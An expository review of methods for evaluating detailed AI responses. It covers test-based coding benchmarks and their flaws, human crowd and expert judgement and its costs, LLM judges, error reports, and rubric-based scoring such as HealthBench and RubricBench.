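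The gap between test scores and merge rates is well established, with a standard error of only 2.7 points. The evidence that tests also distort comparisons between models is much weaker. Test scores seemed to improve faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

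Three of the five models show how a ranking based on tests could be wrong. Maintainers reviewed 60 passing patches from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tests barely separated them, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. With about 60 patches per model, chance can move a merge rate by about 12 percentage points either way, so these samples are too small to re-rank the models by merge rate.

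The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved greatly since, but high benchmark scores still don't guarantee usable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

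### Tests that reject correct solutions

The formula G = S × g assumes that every good response passes. OpenAI checked that assumption for SWE-bench Verified by auditing 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

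In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't require. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

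About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. METR found fewer wrong rejections. It had maintainers review failing patches for 27 problems, and only one had a valid patch that the tests rejected. The two findings are compatible because one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and a badly written test causes a wrong rejection only when a model submits a correct patch that the test excludes.

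If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or details of some problems word for word.

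This does threaten rankings. Two equally capable models will get different scores if one saw more of the solutions in training, and adding more problems from the same public projects won't cancel the advantage. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a mostly automated review flagged 200. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

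Better-written tests would stop rejecting correct patches, as defenders of predefined answers can fairly argue, but they still wouldn't show whether the next programmer could understand the code.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, adds such qualities to the score. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary tests check behaviour. Other checks limit how much of the code a patch may change and confirm that the model's own tests fail on the original code. An LLM judge assesses code quality against written instructions. For some tasks, an LLM also adapts the tests to the names used in a patch, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. A patch that misses any blocking criterion scores 0, and any other patch receives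 a weighted share of the points.

Ordinary tests would miss a flaw in Claude Opus 4.8's answer to one task, which asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, the model's code sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's preferred version, so a test of the output would pass both. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place, and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer made avoiding this split a blocking criterion.

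Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria, and it puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a bug appears in two places and the prompt mentions only one, the model should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
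| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Patches can earn partial scores, so this figure is not the percentage of patches fit to merge.

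The gap between the first and last of the eight models grew from about 11 points to 28. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth, and the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.83. Both versions grade whether code is fit to merge, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when evaluators replace tests with maintainers' criteria.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) allows a rough comparison, as it gives seven models' scores on FrontierCode 1.1 and on Terminal-Bench 4, where hidden tests decide whether a model has solved a task. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.82, almost the same as between the two versions of FrontierCode, although the sets of models differ. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lead on both benchmarks. Lower down, GPT-5.6 Sol trails Grok 4.6 by half a point on FrontierCode but leads it by 17 points on Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks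 differ in both tasks and grading, so either could explain the reversal. To separate them, someone would have to score the same FrontierCode patches twice, once with the tests alone and once with all the criteria.

The fuller criteria also have limits. They came from maintainers who spent more than 40 hours on each task, and they reflect what those maintainers would accept. Other maintainers may disagree. For example, METR's reviewers rejected about 15 human patches that their own projects had already merged.

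## The case for human judgement, and what it costs

FrontierCode relies on maintainers because they decide whether to merge a patch. Supporters of human judgement apply the same reasoning to detailed responses in general. People ask for a response to understand or do something, so a good response serves a reader who knows the subject well enough to notice errors and omissions. If an automatic score disagrees with such readers, the score is presumably wrong, and evaluators can find that out only by comparing the score with the readers' judgements. Most of the papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used an LLM judge reported no such comparison.

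Programs are still better than people at checking whether code runs or a sum is correct. The case for human judgement also depends on readers being informed, and informed readers are scarce. Evaluators often have to choose between many raters who may know little about a question and a few who know a lot.

### Crowds, annotators and experts

Crowd votes are the cheapest form of human judgement. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. Voters know what they wanted from their own prompts, which an outside rater has to guess, but they often can't tell whether an answer is true.

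To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons, using a search engine to verify facts. Each comparison took three to five minutes. The students agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of comparisons and with each other on 79% to 90%. Most of the difference between these rates came from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Evaluators who pay annotators choose the prompts and can have several people rate each response. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, used 2,104 annotators. Paid annotators can judge whether a response is clear and follows instructions, but most have no special knowledge of its subject.

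Domain experts can check the content too. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared unlabelled work by models and a human professional. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five hired experts ranked long reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), experts also explained their choices.

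### What the comparisons cost

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, so comparing ten models with one another involves 45 pairs. With 200 prompts and three raters per comparison, that requires 45 × 200 × 3 = 27,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, the work takes 4,500 hours, more than two years for one full-time rater. An eleventh model adds ten pairs, which require another 6,000 judgements and 1,000 hours.

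Ten minutes is too little for most expert work. At the rates in the three expert studies, the same 27,000 judgements would cost far more:

| Study | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement | Total for 27,000 | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 15–30 minutes | $3.25 | 6,750–13,500 hours, $88,000 | about 80% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 15–17 minutes | about $8 | 6,750–7,500 hours, $220,000 | 55% |
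| Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes | $86 | 49,000 hours, $2.3 million | 71% |

Hwang and colleagues' experts earned $31 an hour on average and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. Each ranking compares three pairs of reports, so the time per judgement is low. A ranking took 90 minutes when the experts also assessed each report on separate criteria. The GDPval time is the average an expert took to grade a task for the first time, so later gradings of the same task may have been quicker. The GDPval cost is based on median wages, which are probably lower than what such experienced people charge.

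The agreement figures aren't directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever only one of two experts declared a tie. Giving those cases half credit raises their agreement rate from 55% to 83%. They also found that experts agree less when the systems are close in quality.

### Cheaper designs and what they give up

One way to reduce the number of judgements is to compare every model with a single fixed baseline. Ten models then need 6,000 judgements, or 1,000 hours, and an eleventh adds only 100 hours. GDPval's baseline is the human professional's work, which also makes the scores easier to interpret. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The evaluation was still expensive because each model needed 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks.

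A fixed baseline rules out direct comparisons between the models. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, with Bradley-Terry strengths of 9, 3 and 1, X beats Y by 75% to 25%, a gap of 50 points. With Z as the baseline, X scores 90% and Y scores 75%, a gap of 15 points, which chance can more easily hide.

The choice of baseline can also change the ranking if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in LLM judges' verdicts, and found that rankings depended heavily on the baseline. It proposes comparing every pair, which is affordable with an LLM judge but brings back the full cost with human judges.

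Adaptive sampling reduces the number of votes needed by using earlier votes to decide what to compare next. Chiang and colleagues' version picks the pair of models for which one more vote should reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation, it cut the votes needed to estimate win rates to a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400. The reduction was much smaller for estimates of the models' overall strengths, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

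In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) save more by only ranking the models. They use a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare. One such algorithm, merge sort, needs at most 25 of the 45 possible pairs to rank ten models.

Within each pair, the program stops collecting votes once it has enough evidence. It keeps a running total for each model, starting at 1. In the simplest case, a vote for a model multiplies its total by 2v and a vote against multiplies it by 2(1 − v), where v is the winner's win rate as estimated from earlier votes. If the models are equally good, the average of these two factors is 1, so the total has no tendency to grow and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A program that accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore declare a winner at 20. If the true win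 rate is w and the estimate is accurate, the number of votes needed is roughly

ln 20 / [w ln 2w + (1 − w) ln 2(1 − w)].

This gives about 23 votes when the better model wins 75% of the time and about 600 when it wins 55%. The full design collects 600 judgements on every pair, so nearly all the reduction comes from pairs that are easy to separate.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also had a language model pick prompts on which people would probably have a clear preference. These beat random prompts in only 57% to 59% of trials. On votes for 46 models from Chatbot Arena, their quicksort version used 9.7% of the data. Its ranking agreed with voters' preferences 61.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley-Terry ranking based on all the votes. Across three datasets, their method used 7% to 22% of the judgements. For the ten models, that would mean 315 to 990 hours, although sorting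 skips a smaller share of the pairs when there are fewer models.

The program stops as soon as it has a winner, so it doesn't measure the win rate accurately. Evaluators learn which model is better but not by how much. The preference data also contained many cycles. A sorting algorithm produces a ranking even when there are cycles, and it skips many of the comparisons that would reveal them.

A more drastic way to save money is to replace the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The researchers still recommend human grading. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports ratings on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model makes the comparisons.

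### Why experts prefer one answer

Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. The questions came from two Reddit forums, ELI5 and AskHistorians. For each question, an expert compared either two human answers or a human answer and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The 260 judgements, covering 140 pairs, cost $845. On average across the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time, but the rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history.

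The researchers then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 by crowd workers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI study. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The experts mentioned factual accuracy more often (36 times versus 20) and were twice as likely to treat completeness as decisive (12 versus 6). Crowd workers cared more about conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

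One expert compared two answers about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to the one with a single theory, but noted that both missed genetics. Someone who didn't know the subject could count the causes in each answer but would not notice that genetics was missing.

Even experts in the same field often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing different aspects of an answer. They conclude that a single overall score is "not meaningful" because aspects such as completeness and conciseness can conflict.

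Two readers can give the same scores on every aspect and still prefer different answers. Suppose both give answer A a 5 for completeness and a 2 for conciseness, and answer B a 3 and a 5. If one reader gives completeness 70% of the weight and conciseness the rest, A scores 4.1 and B scores 3.6. If the other gives completeness only 40%, A scores 3.2 and B scores 4.2.

This is a good reason not to treat one expert's overall verdict as a fact about the answer. Overall verdicts can still be useful, because if most readers weigh the aspects in a way that favours one model, its win rate will reflect that.

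### What later studies add

Hwang and colleagues reach a similar position. They compared experts' preferences with scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, and found a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.40 for the ranking of six systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. They conclude that overall preferences are suitable for checking how a benchmark ranks systems, but not how it scores single reports. The evidence that they are suitable for checking rankings is weak, since a correlation of 0.40 among six systems could easily arise by chance.

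Their evidence for asking experts about each aspect separately is stronger. The benchmark's score for covering the necessary points matched experts' overall preferences in only 25% of comparisons. When the experts rated coverage itself, agreement rose to about 60%.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) combined Xu and colleagues' data with other sources to collect 1.3 million preferences between long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They analysed about 5,000 of these comparisons on nine aspects and found that coherence and completeness best predicted which answer people preferred. About 70% of that sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and automated tools scored the aspects, so the result describes popular answers more than expert standards.

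Agreement also depends on the topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

### How reliable is the standard?

If experts disagree this much, it is hard to say what an automatic method should match. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set minimum agreement levels of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance to test whether an LLM judge was adequate. The human experts reached only 0.53 on whether an answer stated a given claim, and 0.49 on a finer three-way label. Two LLM judges agreed with an expert more (kappa 0.55 and 0.59) than two experts agreed with each other (0.48).

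That doesn't necessarily mean the judges are better than the experts as a group. Suppose each expert labels 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes mistakes independently. Two experts will then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. A judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with each expert on 77%, but a less accurate judge might do the same if it shares the experts' mistakes. An automatic method can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but this doesn't prove that it is accurate. Using the majority verdict of several experts removes much of the random error, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

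One such shared tendency may be a preference for length. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the preferences of Xu and colleagues' experts 68% of the time, better than every automatic method they tested except a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. Longer answers are often more complete, so preferring them is a bias only when readers reward words that add nothing. Some evaluators apply a statistical correction for length to reduce this bias.

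Confident style can mislead raters more seriously. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers, paid roughly $15 an hour, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

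Short-form tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge by exact match, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

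Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, since exact match penalises chatty answers. But the imitation models also failed to improve on MMLU and on a coding test. The crowd workers may still have been right about most of the 255 prompts, since a model can handle everyday requests well and still answer fewer factual questions correctly. But they missed the gap in factual knowledge, which cheap tests with predefined answers revealed. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so replacing them with an LLM judge would not have solved the problem.

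Human standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't fully explain the increase. Accounting for prompt difficulty barely changed the trend.

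In 2024, though, the better model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Pairwise preferences therefore seem safer than ratings for comparisons over time, and a rating of 4 out of 5 from 2023 may mean something different a year later.

### Disagreement between readers

Defenders of human judgement can reply that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in what readers need. A student may want every step of an explanation that a specialist would find tedious. Hwang and colleagues' results fit this view. One expert's overall preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. With only five experts and a few dozen comparisons each, some of these patterns could be chance. Showing raters the same pairs again later would help distinguish preference from chance, because a rater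 with a settled preference should make the same choice twice.

The reply works for matters of taste and purpose, but not for factual errors. Readers can reasonably differ over how long an answer about blood clots should be. But one of Xu and colleagues' experts objected that blood thinners cannot break clots down, and a reader who missed that error would be mistaken about the answer, whatever their needs.

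A win rate can hide differences in what readers need. If half of readers want a thorough answer and half want a brief one, a thorough model and a brief model will each win 50% of the votes. Two models with nearly identical answers would get the same result if voters chose between them at random. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by separating the votes by type of reader, or by asking voters for their reasons.

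## The case for scores that come with reasons

Collecting reasons from thousands of voters would be slow, but an LLM judge can write them at little extra cost. If the judge returns only a number, such as 2 out of 5 for the padded salt answer, the developer has to guess which faults lowered the score.

Advocates of explanation-producing evaluation make four claims for adding reasons:

- Reasons can show where in a response the errors are.
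- A person can check the judgement by reading them.
- Developers can learn what to fix.
- The score itself may move closer to the one people would give.

Each claim could be true without the others. A judge might find every error but weigh them badly, or give accurate scores with useless reasons. Even when the scores are accurate and the reasons useful, the stated reasons may not have produced the scores.

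### Error reports

In 2023, two teams trained small models to list errors instead of returning only a score. One of these models, InstructScore (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compares a text, typically a translated sentence, with a reference. For each error, it gives the type, location, severity and an explanation. A program then deducts 5 points for every major error and 1 for every minor one. The model lists at most five errors per sentence, so scores range from 0 down to −25.

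TIGERScore (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) works without a reference and handles longer texts, such as summaries and answers to open questions. For each error, it sets a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points and suggests a correction.

With InstructScore's penalties, a report on the padded salt answer might look like this:

| Type | Place | Severity | Explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "gives off heat as it dissolves" | Major | Road salt absorbs a little heat as it dissolves | −5 |
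| False statement | "works however cold the weather gets" | Major | Road salt stops working below about −21 degrees | −5 |
| Irrelevant material | Greeting and closing sentence | Minor | They don't help to answer the question | −1 |

The score is −5 − 5 − 1 = −11. A developer can see which errors lowered the score, but the total can mislead. The one-line answer "Salt melts ice by warming the road" has one major error and scores −5, higher than the padded answer, even though the padded answer gives the right mechanism. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that long outputs often collect several errors, while a short output that is wrong throughout may be counted as having only one.

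Both teams relied on GPT-4 because they lacked a large supply of error reports written by people. Xu, Wang and colleagues had it rewrite good sentences to include a set number of errors, each of a given type and severity, and explain each one. For most of TIGERScore's 42,484 training examples, GPT-4 analysed the outputs of real systems. Both models were therefore trained on GPT-4's judgments of what counts as an error.

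### Are the listed errors real?

Human experts checked TIGERScore's explanations by reading 50 error reports from each of seven datasets. The reports listed 459 errors, and the experts found nothing wrong with the explanations of 295 (64.3%). Jiang and colleagues describe this as the share of analyses that were reasonable, but the experts judged each error separately, and a report that lists several errors is less likely to be sound throughout. If flaws in the explanations were independent, both explanations would be sound in only about 41% of reports that list two errors.

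The experts also gave each report an overall mark from 1 to 5. The paper's figure of 70.8% positive marks includes 3s, the middle of the scale. About 51% of the reports received a 4 or 5.

Another test used reference answers, in which TIGERScore should find no errors. The larger version passed 94.5% of the reference answers to long-form questions but only 25.3% of the reference solutions to mathematics problems. It reported nonexistent errors in about three quarters of the mathematics solutions.

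InstructScore also reported errors that did not exist. One report listed as an error the phrase "whole family loves reading", which appeared in the reference but not in the translation. To reduce such mistakes, Xu, Wang and colleagues had the model write several reports on each text, used GPT-4 to check them for ten kinds of fault, and retrained the model on the best ones. Three people then checked reports on 100 translations. The share of correct explanations had risen from 75.6% to 86.1%, and the share of errors explained had risen from 81.9% to 85.0%.

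A small model could locate most of the errors in a sentence when it had a reference to compare with. TIGERScore's task is closer to judging a detailed response, and its explanations were much less reliable. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to the mistakes in an error report written today.

### Rubrics

In a rubric, each criterion carries points, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program calculates the score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

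score = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ) / (sum of the positive p values),

where pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the salt question could have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Clear answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that salt lowers the freezing point of water | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that salty water stays liquid below 0 degrees | +3 | Met | Not met |
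| Mentions that salt stops working in severe cold | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Claims that dissolving salt warms the road | −3 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 10, so the padded answer scores (5 − 3)/10 = 20% and the clear answer scores 100%. A response meets a negative criterion when it has the fault described, and a response with enough faults can score below zero.

The rubric applies the same standard to every response and records what a response leaves out. But it covers only what its writer foresaw. If the writer had not expected anyone to say that dissolving salt warms the road, the padded answer would have scored 50%. A general criterion such as "makes no false claims" would cover unexpected errors, but the judge would have to find them unaided, as it did before the rubric.

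*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, describes two industry benchmarks on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents. In both, points deducted for unsupported additions account for most of the difference in scores between the leading models.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to score responses to 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets them.

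HealthBench uses macro F1 to measure agreement between the judge and physicians. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge matches. Macro F1 averages this score with the one for "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that always answers "met" can't exceed 0.5.

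GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the same data. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a smaller judge, Gemma-4-31B, on all 29,511 response-criterion pairs, each labelled by two to five physicians. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another.

In a smaller comparison, however, judges agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, reported agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for judges and 0.728 for physicians on 52 of the original English cases. The full HealthBench set is better evidence, and it suggests that a judge agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would.

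The physicians' labels, however, cover only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, and most of the 48,562 criteria each apply to only one conversation. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these conversation-specific criteria, and the gap between the two judges varied by type of criterion. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even with an identical rubric.

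Scores for single responses are also rough when physicians do the grading. In the Japanese study, pairs of physicians applied the same criteria to the same response in 78 cases. Their scores differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

The direct successor is *HealthBench Professional*, by Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026). Its 525 cases use tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The score is adjusted for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

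*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, counted 1,135 criteria in the benchmark and checked them against clinical guidelines, using a language model and manual review. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one, so most of the physicians' standards reflect more than personal taste.

Hicks and colleagues also had physicians answer every task themselves, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. OpenAI has since added a mental health benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

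### Who should write the criteria

Few evaluators can recruit hundreds of physicians, but a language model can draft a rubric for almost nothing. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much is lost when a model writes the rubric. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses on which people had already stated a preference. The selection favoured pairs that might mislead a judge, for instance because the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or looked better organised.

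For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The same judges then compared the responses without a rubric, with one they had written themselves, and with the merged human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the response people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
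|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the misleading pairs. Model-written rubrics raised DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy by 19 points but the other judges' by less than 7. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, and generating more model-written rubrics didn't close that gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two human-written criteria per prompt.

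The model-written rubrics tended to leave out what the human writers considered essential. Five methods of generating them reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%.

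This is strong evidence that the source of the criteria matters, because only the rubric changed for each judge. The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to ordinary pairs, where the longer or tidier response is often the better one.

Human-written criteria also need to be specific. Dhole and colleagues gave a judge, Qwen3-30B, 5 to 14 broad human-written criteria per dataset, such as coherence and emotional appeal. It chose the better response in 52% of HealthBench pairs, 76% of argument pairs and 62% of pairs from a general preference dataset. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 64%, 90% and 79% with no rubric. The judges differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the criteria did harm, but the broad criteria didn't make up for the weaker judge.

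RubricsTree, a system for judging personal health assistants, is meant to provide specific criteria without requiring a new rubric for every prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, had a panel of experts review 4,000 real user queries and agree on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree. For each query, a language model selects the branches that apply. Every branch divides its weight equally among its sub-branches, so no one has to set points by hand.

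Six other experts then judged responses for comparison. The baseline was an LLM judge that rates responses on general principles. Agreement with the experts on whole responses rose from 0.291 to 0.876, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match exactly. Agreement on single criteria, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.431 to 0.787. The improvement was smallest for questions about symptoms, where kappa rose from 0.540 to 0.724.

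Part of this gain may come from asking easier questions. Two raters will agree more readily on whether a response mentions a patient's resting heart rate than on how helpful it is. Since kappa was calculated for single criteria, the experts presumably answered the same narrow questions as the judge. High agreement on those questions does not show that the criteria together describe what a physician would call a good response.

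### Clearer wording and agreement

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and an evaluator could try to revise it without paying for more human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this in October 2026. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any results, though in their own records rather than an outside registry.

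They used five judges from three companies. For each rubric, they identified the parts on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them, adding examples where it could. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other parts in the same way. They did not use human ratings in the editing. The table shows how agreement changed compared with the original rubrics, with 95% confidence intervals.

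| Dataset | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (conversations) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. It resembles kappa but allows for several raters and for rating scales. Only the rise on SummEval met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. The control edits produced almost none of that rise, so rewriting the disputed parts made the judges more consistent. The rewriting did not bring them measurably closer to people on any dataset. The fall on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

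Han and Kim suggest that an editor who sees only the judges' disagreement can't know which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric asks for a "concise" summary, and some judges take this to mean short while others take it to mean free of repetition. If the editor changes the wording to "under 60 words", the judges will agree more often, but they will be judging the wrong thing if the human raters were looking for repetition.

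The HealthBench result is a weak test of the idea, because the edits changed only five of the 34 criteria and affected 15% of the items. The SummEval result is more informative, because the edits worked as intended. It means that evaluators can't use agreement among judges as a substitute for checking against human judgments.

### Does writing reasons improve the score?

Each part of a language model's output can depend only on what comes before it, so written reasons can influence a score only if they precede it. This is an argument for asking for reasons first, but it does not guarantee that they will help.

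InstructScore calculates its score from the error report, so its reasons always come before the score. On Chinese-to-English translations, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.403 (Kendall's τ). GPT-4, prompted for a score directly, reached 0.382. But COMET-22, which returns only a number and was trained on human ratings, reached 0.428. These systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what the reasons contributed.

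Retraining InstructScore raised the share of correct explanations by more than 10 percentage points, but the correlation between its scores and human ratings stayed at 0.40. The score depends only on the number and severity of errors, so an explanation can improve without changing the score.

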